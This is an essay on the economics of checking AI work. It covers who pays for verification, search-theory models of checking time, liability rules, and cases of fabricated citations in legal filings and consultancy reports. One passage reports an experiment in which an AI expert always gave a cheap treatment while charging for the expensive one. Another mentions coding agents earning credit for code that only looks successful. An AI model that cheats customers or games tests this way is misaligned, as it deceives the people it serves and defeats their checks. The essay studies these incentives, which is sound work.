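# Which domains will pay to verify AI work, and which will leave it unchecked

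## What counts as checking AI work, and who might pay for it

AI systems now draft legal briefs, software, clinical notes, financial analyses and answers about the news faster than people can check them. Verification, or checking, is the work of finding out whether a particular AI output is correct and fit for use before anyone relies on it. It takes time and often expertise, and people mostly pay for it where they stand to gain. Who gains differs a good deal between a courtroom, a hospital and a news site, and the amount of AI work that people use unchecked probably does too.

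In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who ask the same AI model for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, the financial reports that listed companies must publish. Writing the brief by hand takes ninety minutes. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and sends it after six minutes. A manager who measured only time would prefer the second analyst, who finished twenty-eight minutes sooner. In Lijo's view, that analyst hasn't saved any time yet, because the two wrong figures are still in the brief and may take time to deal with later.

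Those twenty-eight minutes, some of which were spent on repairs, are roughly the brief's verification cost, meaning the time, money and expertise it takes to check one output to a given standard. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models checking as an effort that begins with conspicuous errors and whose cost rises as it moves on to independent recomputation, comparison with outside sources and expert advice. A quick read of the brief would catch a revenue figure with three digits missing. Catching last year's revenue in place of this year's would require a comparison with the filing, and someone who does not know accounting might miss an operating margin calculated from the wrong line.

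How the producer lays out the work also affects how much effort it takes to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), which deals with scientific papers, points out that an author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If the brief goes to ten directors without page references, each director who wants to check it has to hunt for the same figures.

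An escaped error is one that is still in the output when someone uses it, and the second analyst's brief has two. Suppose a client sells a shareholding because the brief understates a profit margin. The social cost of the error is all the damage it causes, whoever bears it. The private cost is the part that falls on whoever decided how much to check, here the analyst, and may be no more than an awkward phone call. Lijo describes the downstream cost as "paid by someone, often someone else".

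People do not necessarily check AI work too little. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that run AI agents and can buy verification, such as hidden tests that stop a coding agent from earning credit for code that only looks successful. If the firms' AI capacity is fixed and they share no risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare, because their owners buy slightly too much of it. When firms do share a risk, verification has the added benefit of making losses less likely. In the model, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification also raises welfare, even where adding verification without reducing capacity would not.

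Detection delay is the time between the use of an output and the moment its error shows. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a range from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. The paper includes this delay in the cost of verification, because whoever vouches for the work stays liable until the outcome is known. For comparing fields, it is better to separate delay from cost, because a check can cost little even when the delay is long. *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) recounts how the consulting firm KPMG published a report on AI agents in October 2025 and had to withdraw it the following June, after GPTZero, an AI-detection company, found fabrications in it. Any reader could have looked up the report's 45 citations during those eight months.

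Some errors never become apparent. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it, as with a diagnosis or legal advice. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) applies this idea to knowledge work done with AI, where only an expert may be able to tell whether an output was correct, even after someone has used it.

### Tests and signatures

Checking AI work means finding out whether a particular output is right, such as whether an analyst's brief has a wrong figure in it. Tests run before a model's release estimate how often it errs across many tasks, so passing them doesn't settle whether that brief is correct. For example, the AI voice company ElevenLabs was certified under AIUC-1, a standard that puts a system through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with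 AIUC-1 Certification*. Customers run over three million voice agents on the company's platform, and the simulations cannot establish whether one of those agents quoted the right refund policy to a particular caller this morning.

Test results do bear on how much checking an output needs, since reading every draft from a system that almost never errs would be a waste. But the error rate has to be measured on the same kind of work. Lijo argues that only a run of audited drafts on the task in question, not a leaderboard score, can justify skipping the check. Who should audit the companies that build the models is a separate dispute. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would stake their own capital on the risk assessment. Such insurance might make models safer without anyone opening the three companies' filings.

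A signature can also take the place of a check. In a real check, someone compares the output with something outside it and can reject it. A Delaware brief containing AI-invented legal authorities did not get such a check. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken the rules of professional conduct, but sanctioned only the other two.

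Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an odder case. A lawyer learned that the quotations in his court filing did not exist, and he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had a written AI policy and over 200 trained staff. A survey would count all of that as oversight, but none of it amounted to reading the cases.

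### Who might pay

The possible payers are the producer of the work, its buyer, an insurer, a counterparty, the state, and nobody.

The producer pays when the first analyst's employer covers twenty-eight minutes of salaried time. Producers are often well placed to check because they know what they asked the model for and which sources it had, but they are also the ones under pressure to deliver. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray describes companies whose staff review AI-written code line by line until there is too much to realistically audit, and the code often ships anyway.

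A buyer can check work on delivery. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government of Western Australia paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities and is now asking for a refund. The study cited sources that do not exist, and its appendix gave the total of two costs as A$399 million when they add up to A$659 million. The first public warning came from a post on Reddit, and Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credits "internet sleuths" with the discovery. Whatever checking the government did on receipt, it seems to have learned of the errors from strangers, even though it had the strongest interest in a correct report.

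Insurers pay to have AI checked when they expect to pay for its failures. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, reports that some insurers now examine a client's AI systems before granting cover, in something close to a technical audit. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC, the startup behind the ElevenLabs certificate, offers policies whose price depends on how safe the insured system is. These insurers check systems rather than individual pieces of work, so one that examines a bank's AI tools will not read the bank's briefs. The Stack reports that other insurers, including AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley, are asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

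A counterparty check is one made by someone who gains from finding the error, such as opposing counsel or a short seller, who profits when a share price falls. In April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a bankruptcy judge for a filing with AI-invented citations. The firm's standard review had missed them, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, caught them, and a Sullivan & Cromwell partner called to thank it, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Such checkers sometimes recover their costs. In a New York case, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

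The state pays when a public body does the looking. In the Delaware case the court itself discovered the invented authorities, on public time.

Some work has no one with both the duty and the money to check it. Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, describes the case of a $1.6 million government report in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The watchdog said it had no power to investigate, and a local news outlet did so instead. In a similar case in Australia, Deloitte's A$440,000 report for a federal department, published in July 2025, contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version appeared in October after Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, raised the alarm (Newsday, 2025). No one had hired Rudge to check the report. Volunteers like him do find errors, but they choose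 what to read and may never read a dull report on a subject without enthusiasts.

### Four questions for every field

Whether any of these parties will pay for checking depends largely on four questions, which apply to the analysts' brief as well as to a hospital or a newsroom.

1. Who bears the cost of an escaped error? For the brief it is mostly the client, unless a contract or a court moves the loss back to the analyst.
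2. How soon does the error show? A wrong revenue figure may come to light at the client's next meeting with the company. If the client simply decides not to invest, it may never do so.
3. Who gains by finding it? If the brief supports a takeover bid, the other side's bankers do. If it is background reading, probably no one.
4. What does a check cost? Here about half an hour, with public documents that anyone can open.

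The cost of checking doesn't by itself settle whether anyone will pay for it, though people tend to look at cost first. Looking up a citation costs about the same in a court filing as in a consultant's report. But opposing lawyers read the filing with a motive to find fault, and a judge can fine whoever signed it. The consultant's report may have no such reader, and the public bears much of the loss if a government acts on its errors.

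### Unchecked is not the same as harmful

"Unchecked" work is work that people used without checking, whether or not harm followed. Plenty of work is not worth checking, either because the stakes are low or because the system that produced it rarely makes mistakes. Lijo found an example of the second case while testing AI reviewers on briefs like the one above. A small AI model drafted 140 of them without an error. In one comparison, an AI reviewer went through every line of 20 such drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

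Lijo calculated that 140 clean briefs put the error rate below 2.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Lijo counted each lookup as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours, so a full check saves time only when more than 4.5 percent of drafts are wrong. By that estimate, the review was a waste. The result covers one model on one simple kind of task, and the 140 briefs were not fully independent of one another. It also depends on an audit of every brief against the filings, so many drafts had to be checked to learn that later ones could go unchecked.

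Catalini and colleagues take a stricter view. In their model, AI work that nobody can afford to verify adds nothing to real output, and it wastes resources in proportion to how far the AI systems' aims depart from their users'. That may suit an agent that runs for weeks toward a goal nobody can measure, but it would treat correct and useful work in Lijo's 140 briefs as worthless. Errors that escape checking also vary in their effects. The Western Australian government says it has been told that the mistakes in the merger study change neither its modeling nor its findings. Estimating the damage from unchecked output therefore requires multiplying the amount of it by an error rate and a cost per error, and for most fields both numbers are rough.

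### What the evidence can show

There are several kinds of evidence on these questions, each with limits. Economic theory can be used to predict what people will do under given incentives, but not how strong those incentives are in a real hospital or bank. The history of older markets for checking, such as financial auditing, shows what people paid for over decades, but AI may since have changed the costs. Experiments are the best guide to cause and effect because researchers can plant known errors and count how many a checker finds. However, participants seldom face real penalties, and Lijo cautions that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. Court records, code repositories and similar traces come from real work with real stakes, but they include only the errors that someone found. They probably also overstate the share of invented citations, which are easy to look up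 and impossible to defend. In the Western Australian study, critics had spotted the false references before anyone reported the wrong sums. Surveys and adoption data have the broadest coverage but rely on self-reports, which can be far off. In a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, software developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Lijo prefers a blind audit of finished work, some done with AI and some without, which would count escaped errors directly.

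## When checking pays for the person who does it

The careful analyst in Lijo's example stopped checking the brief after thirty-four minutes, although it could still have contained a third wrong figure. Lijo also gives a mathematical model of the decision whether to continue, which treats checking as a search for something that may not be there.

### How long to check a draft

Suppose that a share q of an AI system's drafts contain an error, and that a checker with a faulty draft needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding the error within V minutes is then

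1 − exp(−V/κ)

If κ is 5, a checker finds 63 percent of errors in five minutes, 86 percent in ten and 95 percent in fifteen. Every five minutes, the checker finds the same share of the remaining errors, so the number found keeps falling.

The formula comes from naval warfare. Richardson's *Search Theory* dates the field to the Second World War, when Bernard Koopman and his colleagues worked in the US Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group. A crew looking for a submarine, like someone checking an AI draft, has to decide how long to search a place that may be empty. Lijo's *The Theory of Search* credits the rule for the best amount of effort to Koopman (1957). Under that rule, searchers skip the places where the target is unlikely to be, and search the others until each has the same remaining chance of containing it. An AI draft is the simplest case, with only one place to search.

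To apply the rule, the checker needs two costs. An error that the checker finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs c minutes later on, so finding it saves c − R. After V minutes, the chance that the draft still holds an error nobody has found is q × exp(−V/κ). If the error is there, another minute has roughly a 1 in κ chance of finding it. Checking is worth continuing as long as the next minute saves more than a minute on average. For a draft that nobody has looked at yet, the expected saving is q(c − R)/κ per minute. When that is less than one, checking isn't worth starting. This gives a threshold error rate, written q†, below which checking does not pay:

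q† = κ/(c − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Lijo's own example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600. The table adds a lower and a higher cost of error, and assumes that 5 percent of drafts are wrong.

| Cost of an escaped error (c) | Threshold error rate (q†) | Best checking time | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
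| 60 minutes | 10% | none | 50 |
| 600 minutes | 0.85% | 9 minutes | 8.5 |
| 6,000 minutes | 0.08% | 20 minutes | 0.8 |

If a missed error wastes 60 minutes, the first minute of checking would save less than half a minute, so nobody checks. If it wastes 600 minutes, sending drafts out unread would lose an average of 30 minutes per draft. Nine minutes of checking reduces that to about 14 minutes, including the check, repairs and the errors that still get through. If a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes, the best length of check increases by less than 12 minutes, because most errors are easy to catch early in the check.

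All three rows could describe the same error. Lijo's checker counts all the damage, whoever suffers it, but a real checker may count only their own share. Suppose a client would lose a hundred hours to a wrong figure, and the analyst would lose one hour apologizing. The client would want the analyst to spend twenty minutes checking the figure against the filings, but the analyst would have no reason to do it.

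The thresholds also depend on whether the checker can stop early. In Lijo's test of AI reviewers, the 4.5 percent threshold for the same ten-hour error applies to looking up every number in the brief. Checking finds the most in the first few minutes, so a checker who can stop then has reason to start at a much lower error rate.

### Faster, but no cleaner

Just as many errors can escape checking when the AI is better. With c at 600 minutes, a checker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the model is wrong 10 percent of the time, and less than one minute if it is wrong 1 percent of the time. In both cases, 8.5 drafts in 1,000 go out with an error. The checker stops when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to q†, whichever model wrote the draft, and reaches that point sooner with the better model.

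Once the model's error rate drops below q†, nobody checks its work and all its errors get through. The finished work still has fewer errors than before, because the model makes fewer than the checkers used to miss.

Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate, so each tenfold drop in errors saves about 2.3κ minutes, or 11.5 here, as long as the error rate stays above the threshold. When an escaped error results in 6,000 lost minutes, going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy saves as much checking time as going from 90 to 99 percent, although the gain from 90 to 99 looks far bigger on a leaderboard.

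Making the output easier to check does reduce escaped errors. Suppose page references halve the time it takes to find a wrong figure, so that κ falls to 2.5. For the model that is wrong 5 percent of the time, the best checking time falls from nine minutes to six, and escaped errors halve. For a model that is wrong 1 percent of the time, the best checking time rises from under a minute to about two minutes, because each minute of checking now catches more errors.

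These results assume that the checker knows the error rate. Someone who believes that the 5 percent model errs only 0.5 percent of the time won't check at all. That saves nine minutes of work per draft, but once missed errors are counted, the total rises from 14 minutes to 30. Someone who overestimates the rate by the same factor, expecting errors in half of all drafts, wastes only about seven minutes. Lijo concludes that distrust is the safer mistake. It is also more visible, because a manager can see slow work immediately but may never trace a missed error back to a skipped check.

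A user also has to check drafts to learn the error rate. If a model makes errors in a share q of drafts, the chance that k drafts in a row are all clean is (1 − q)^k. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than q†, a user needs a run of clean drafts long enough that a model with an error rate of q† would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. That takes about 3/q† audits in a row without an error. For the three costs in the table, that means 29, 352 and nearly 3,600 audits.

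An analyst who writes one brief a week would need almost seven years to collect 352, and the model would probably have changed by then. Even the 140 clean briefs in Lijo's experiment would be well short of that number. A company that produces thousands of similar briefs could finish the audits in weeks and then save checking time on every later brief. Skipping checks is therefore much easier to justify for routine work done in bulk than for one-off reports.

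### How far the search model holds

Lijo's model allows only one error that matters per draft, but the brief in his example has two. The formula still works if each error causes separate damage, the same reading can find any of them, and q is redefined as the average number of errors per draft. With two errors in each faulty draft, the best check at c = 600 would take 12 minutes instead of nine.

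The harder problem is that errors come in clusters. A checker who finds one invented citation has good reason to look up all the others, but in the model the checker decides in advance how long to check. Lijo tried a variant in which the checker stops at the first error. In that variant, slightly more drafts go out wrong when the AI is more accurate: about 0.84 percent when it errs 2 percent of the time, compared with about 0.60 percent when it errs 30 percent of the time.

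The search curve may not fit either. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called it fairly realistic for many military uses but saw "definite drawbacks" in others, and worked out a solution that does not depend on it. Checking a brief with nine figures is unlike searching an ocean, because the checker can look up all nine and be finished. But someone who doesn't know how to calculate an operating margin can stare at a wrong one for an hour, and more time won't help them find the error.

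When Lijo replaced the curve with two others, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the rate of escaped errors changed as the model improved. The result about misplaced trust still held, as overrating the model never led to more checking or fewer escaped errors in 12 comparisons.

The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that every repair works. It predicts that better AI models leave escaped errors unchanged, but Lijo lists this prediction as untested. The prediction is best read as a warning against assuming that quality rises with accuracy, not as an estimate for any real office.

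### By hand, with a check, or on trust

In Lijo's model, the worker always starts from an AI draft. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* adds the option of doing the task by hand. Workers differ in how well they spot the AI's errors and how easily they can do the task themselves. They choose what share of their tasks to delegate and how hard to check, and they redo a task when they catch an error. As in the search model, workers are assumed to find fewer and fewer additional errors as they put more effort into checking. The paper cites Koopman's *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (1956) for this assumption.

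In the paper's illustrative example, a small difference in effort can change behavior sharply. A worker gets a task right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The worker gains 8 points from success and loses 6 from failure, so accepting the AI's lower success rate lowers the average payoff by 1.4 points. Someone who is bad at spotting errors therefore does the task by hand only if it takes less than 1.4 points of effort. A worker for whom it takes 1.35 does everything by hand and succeeds 75 percent of the time, while a slightly slower colleague, at 1.45, delegates everything without reading it and succeeds 65 percent of the time.

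A small increase in checking skill can also produce a jump in AI use. A worker who needs one point of effort to do the task by hand never uses the AI if their checking skill is 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.36, the same worker delegates every task and checks the results at about three quarters of full effort. The success rate falls from 75 to 74 percent, and the worker saves a little effort. The employer ends up slightly worse off because it has more at stake in each task.

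In the basic model, workers move gradually from blind to checked delegation. As skill improves, they start with very light checks and then check more thoroughly. The change is abrupt only under other assumptions, for example if a light check finds almost nothing, so that only a thorough check can be worth doing.

Better AI can lower quality here. If the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 percent, the worker loses only 0.7 points by delegating blindly, instead of 1.4. A worker who needs one point of effort to do the task by hand and has little skill at checking will now delegate it. That worker's success rate drops from 75 to 70 percent, because the improved AI still succeeds less often than the worker did. This cannot happen in Lijo's model, where the worker uses the AI in any case.

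The jumps arise because the benefit of delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. When the paper adds a cost that rises with heavier reliance on AI, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes gradual. A mix of easy and hard tasks also blurs the boundaries. People in an office are therefore more likely to stop checking one kind of task after another than to stop all checking at once.

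Employers can shift these boundaries. Paying workers for checks that the employer can observe gets more of them to check, but the reward costs money. If a deadline leaves too little time to do a task by hand, however, workers who are poor at checking may delegate it to AI without checking the result, even if they would have preferred to do it themselves.

The paper applies the model to data from one clinician reading chest X-rays. Out of 38 cases, the clinician judged all 14 possible conditions correctly in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. The paper infers from these figures that the clinician had a 9 percent chance of catching an AI error, and that working without the AI was the best choice. That inference rests on the difference between 15 cases and 14. The analysis also leaves out cases in which the clinician overruled a correct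 AI answer, because the model doesn't allow for such mistakes. The paper presents the exercise as a demonstration of how to connect the model to data, and it cannot support more than that.

### A map of tasks

Catalini and colleagues look at the whole economy instead of a single worker. They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it is the task's complexity divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as AI improves. The cost to verify it is

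expert wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

where the feedback delay is the time until the true outcome shows, which is the detection delay when there is an error. Companies automate a task when AI is cheaper than a human wage. People check the result when the cost to verify is below a verification budget, meaning the most that anyone will pay to check it. Together, the two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

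| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues expect the runaway risk zone, where unchecked AI work collects, to grow for two reasons. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, and automation takes away the routine work through which beginners become experts, which makes verification more expensive. In their model, only routine work and deliberate practice build experience, so hours spent checking AI output add none. That seems too strong, since people also learn from correcting other people's work.

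Catalini and colleagues' summary measure is the measurability gap, which is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. A negative gap can be falsely reassuring. If 60 of 100 tasks are cheap to automate, 70 are affordable to verify and 40 are both, the gap is minus 10 points, but 20 tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. They acknowledge this and count such "runaway" tasks separately. That count is more useful for predicting unchecked work.

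Multiplying by the delay is the most doubtful step. It means a ten-minute check costs twice as much if the outcome takes twice as long to appear. Catalini and colleagues justify this by the verifier's continuing liability. That reason suits a venture capital investment, which nobody can fully check in advance, but even there the cost need not grow in proportion to the delay. If the mistake was in the analysis from the start, a ten-year guarantee covers the same mistake as a one-year one, though it ties up money for longer.

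Delay in finding errors can even be a reason to check more. If a wrong formula in a spreadsheet does damage every month until someone notices, a longer delay means more damage, which in Lijo's model justifies a longer check. In the formula of Catalini and colleagues, the same delay makes the check less affordable. Lijo's model fits an owner who will pay for the damage and so has more reason to check work whose errors stay hidden for years, while the formula fits an outside expert, who will charge more to vouch for that work.

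The effect of experience on the cost of checking is also uncertain. The formula divides by experience because experts find problems faster, but Catalini and colleagues note that experts' pay may rise faster than their skill. If an expert with twice the experience works twice as fast and earns three times as much, each check costs 50 percent more. Losing experienced staff would then make checks cheaper under this formula, but it makes them more expensive in the core model, where the wage is fixed.

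Finally, the rule for deciding whether a check fits the budget leaves out how often the AI is wrong, but Lijo's model suggests a way to include it. Even a perfect check is worth no more than q(c − R), which is 29.5 minutes when 5 percent of drafts are wrong and a missed error results in a loss of 600 minutes. If the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, the most time anyone should spend on a check drops to about three minutes. If the budget were set this way, making the AI ten times more reliable would move a brief that takes nine minutes to check from the safe industrial zone into the runaway risk zone.

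## Who bears the cost of an error nobody caught

Spending up to 29.5 minutes on a perfect check makes sense for someone who would suffer all 600 minutes of damage from a missed error. Suppose instead that the analyst would suffer a tenth of the damage and the client the rest. The analyst then has no reason to check, by Lijo's formula with κ = 5, R = 10 and the same 5 percent error rate, and the share of drafts that go out with errors rises from 0.85 to 5 percent.

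Skipping the check cuts that analyst's average loss per draft from nearly ten minutes to three, but raises the client's from under five minutes to 27. The table shows the cases in between.

| Share of the damage the checker bears | Best checking time | Drafts sent out wrong | Average loss per draft, to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 minutes | 0.85% | 14 minutes |
| Half | 5 minutes | 1.7% | 16 minutes |
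| A quarter | under 2 minutes | 3.6% | 23 minutes |
| A tenth | none | 5% | 30 minutes |

Making the checker bear half the damage from an error achieves most of the benefit of making them bear all of it. Below half, losses rise quickly, and checking stops once the checker's share falls below 18 percent, or 110 minutes. That cutoff rises as AI improves. If a model is wrong in 1 percent of drafts, the checker has no reason to check unless they bear at least 85 percent of the damage, so a rule that leads to some checking today could lead to none after the next upgrade.

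The checker's share also depends on whether anyone traces the error. If an analyst would bear the whole loss when caught, but clients trace only one in ten missed errors back to the analyst, the analyst expects to lose 60 minutes per missed error and behaves like the analyst in the last row.

Lijo recommends that anyone who reports time saved with AI also report how much damage each error would have to do to cancel the saving, and let readers estimate the actual damage themselves. The analyst who sent the brief unchecked saved 28 minutes and left two errors in it, so the saving disappears if each error does more than 14 minutes of damage. But if the analyst bears only a tenth of the damage, skipping the check still looks worthwhile to them until each error does 140 minutes of damage.

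### A firm's budget for checking

A firm that runs many AI agents faces the same choice on a larger scale. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, it chooses the verification budget B that minimizes

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × L

Here C(B) is the firm's spending on checks, L is the amount of AI work it deploys, and s(B) is the share of that work it can verify with the budget. τ (tau) measures how well the AI's aims match its users', on a scale from 0 to 1. The product of the last three factors is the amount of work that is both unverified and misdirected. The priced liability, ℓ, is the firm's loss on each unit of that work, through lawsuits, insurance premiums, fines or damage to its reputation.

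The firm does best by raising the budget until another dollar of checking saves only a dollar of liability. A higher ℓ or more AI work therefore justifies a bigger budget, and better-behaved AI justifies a smaller one. If ℓ is zero, everything after the plus sign is zero, so checking only adds expense and the firm spends as little on it as it can.

As a firm's liability for errors falls, the amount worth spending on checks can reach zero while the liability is still well above zero. Suppose a firm sends out 10,000 briefs a year, 500 of them faulty before any checks, and every $100,000 it spends on checking catches 63 percent of the remaining faulty briefs. If each faulty brief that goes out costs the firm $2,000, it should spend about $230,000 on checking, and 50 faulty briefs will go out. At $1,000 each, it should spend about $161,000, and 100 will go out. At $200 or less, it should spend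 nothing, because even the first dollar of checking saves less than a dollar.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert checkers in health care, financial services and defense, where failure is expensive. They expect work to go unchecked where harm is diffuse and enforcement is weak. They also argue that firms learn from one another's checks through shared tools and precedents. Even a firm that paid for all the damage it caused would check a little less than is best for society, because it would ignore that benefit to others.

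The paper's formula leaves out one reason to check. In the paper's full calculation of the firm's profit, output depends on how much of the AI's work the firm has verified. If customers pay more for verified work, the firm will check some work even when ℓ is zero. But customers have to be able to recognize verified work, and with expert services they often can't.

### When the buyer cannot tell

Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for services that buyers can't judge even after receiving them, in a 1973 paper on fraud. Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer brought the main theories together in a 2006 review. The standard model has three kinds of fraud, in which sellers provide too little, provide too much, or charge for work they didn't do.

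A consultant who sends an unread AI draft and bills for a checked one may wrong the client in two ways. The client overpays even if the draft happens to be right, and in that case will probably never find out. If the draft is wrong, the client also gets a worse brief than they paid for.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested how people trade in such a market when the expert is an AI. Four experts compete for four consumers, each of whom has a big or a small problem with equal probability. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer. The expert can see which problem the consumer has and chooses between a treatment that costs 6 and solves both kinds, and one that costs 2 and solves only small problems. Consumers see the experts' prices and get 1.6 if they choose not to trade. Without rules, an expert can use the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under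 the liability rule, the expert must solve the problem.

About 300 people played as consumers with human experts, and about 200 in each of three versions with AI experts. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to maximize the earnings of the human it played for. The versions differed in whether the AI also had data from earlier games.

| | Human experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers who approached an expert, no rules | 66% | 44–50% |
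| Consumers who approached an expert, liability | 78% | 77–78% |
| Share of possible income achieved, no rules | 61% | 37–38% |
| Share of possible income achieved, liability | 84% | 83–84% |

Without rules, consumers were right to be wary of the AI, which always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Only about 30 percent of the human experts intended to cheat even one consumer. With liability, the difference in trust between the AI and human experts disappeared. Consumers still got a worse deal from two of the three versions of the AI because those versions set higher prices. A group of four consumers earned 7.6 on average with the version that had no extra data, and 10.1 with human experts.

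The result supports only a very strong form of liability. Erlei's experts could not leave a big problem unsolved, but a real client has to discover the error, prove it and collect the money. The AI's dishonesty also came partly from its instructions.

Disclosure partly substituted for liability. In a further experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal. With no other rules, 80 percent of consumers approached an expert when they could see the chosen goals, and 66 percent when they couldn't. Making the goals visible also reduced the share of experts who picked an AI told to maximize its owner's earnings, from 53 to 11 percent. Consumers could rely on what they saw because the researcher controlled the software. A company's statement about how its AI works, or how carefully its staff check it, would deserve less trust.

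When AI systems are on both sides of the market, liability seems to matter at least as much. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) had GPT-5.1 play both experts and consumers in 50 one-off markets for each combination of rules and goals. Without rules, the AI consumers avoided every kind of expert except one told to maximize the total earnings of both sides. That expert attracted nearly all of them, but its prices were so low that it lost money. Under liability, all consumers took part, whatever the expert's goal.

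### Too poor to pay

Legal liability also fails when the person who caused the damage cannot pay for it. Steven Shavell, an economist who studies law, analyzed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Someone who has $60,000 and causes $600,000 of harm can lose only $60,000, and has no financial reason to guard against the rest. If the analyst in Lijo's example could cover only 60 of the 600 minutes of damage, she would check no more under full liability than if she were liable for a tenth of the damage.

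The form of liability affects how much people check. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took too little care. Suppose a court treats the nine-minute check as sufficient care. An analyst who does it then owes nothing, so the check is worthwhile for anyone who could pay for at least about 220 minutes of damage, or 37 percent of the total. Under strict liability, an analyst who could pay only that much would check for less than four minutes. Negligence therefore works better when people can't pay for all the damage, provided that the court can tell whether they checked.

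Neither rule works for someone with almost nothing to lose. Legislators can require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, or set rules on checking that apply before any harm occurs. They can also make a richer party pay, and with AI the obvious candidate is the company that developed the system.

### The user or the developer

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares liability for the professional who uses an AI tool with liability for its developer. The user, such as an engineer deciding whether to build an unusual bridge, can choose a safe option, which earns nothing, or a risky one. In the paper's numerical example, the risky option earns the user 4 but has a 30 percent chance of doing 20 of harm to other people and 4 of harm to the user's reputation.

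The AI tool recommends one of the options. Its recommendation is right when the tool is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates. The user can run a check that costs 0.2 and catches 80 percent of hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the tool more reliable, but buyers cannot see whether the developer has done so.

If users are liable, they check when it is worthwhile. With these numbers, they check a recommendation to go ahead if the tool is reliable between 14 and 89 percent of the time. They ignore the tool if it is less reliable than that, and follow its recommendation without checking if it is more reliable. These choices are also the best for society, given the tool's quality. But the developer has no reason to improve the tool, since it pays for none of the harm and can't charge for quality that buyers can't see.

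If the developer is liable, it improves the tool, for example from 50 to 63 percent reliability. Users then stop checking and follow every favorable recommendation, because they gain 4 by going ahead and risk only their reputation, an average loss of at most 1.2.

Which arrangement is better depends on the technology's initial reliability. In the example, the threshold is about 65 percent reliability, at which the tool gives the right recommendation about 83 percent of the time because half its hallucinations are right by luck. Below that threshold, society does better when users are liable, because it needs their checks. Above it, the developer's improvements are worth more than the checks they replace.

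Making the developer liable may increase total welfare but let more errors through. With a tool that starts at 70 percent reliability, harm occurs in 0.9 percent of cases when users are liable. When the developer is liable, reliability rises to about 80 percent, but nobody checks, and harm occurs in 2.9 percent of cases. Total welfare is still slightly higher because users don't spend resources on checking and go ahead with some good projects that they would have dropped after catching a hallucination. Someone who cares mainly about the people harmed could reasonably prefer user liability, even though the model assumes that victims receive full compensation.

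A legislature would find the switching point hard to use because it depends on the harm, the cost of a check and the tool's reliability at a particular task. The same chatbot might be above it for summarizing contracts and below it for calculating drug doses. De Chiara and colleagues also show that the dilemma disappears if buyers can observe reliability. Users should then be liable, since they would pay more for a more reliable tool, which would give the developer a reason to build one. Independent testing may therefore do more good than shifting liability from one party to the other.

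A compromise would let users pass liability to the developer if they can show that they checked. In the model, this leads to too much checking, some of it only for show. If a court can see that users checked but not what they found, a user with little reputation at stake may discover a hallucination and go ahead anyway, because having checked is enough to shift the liability.

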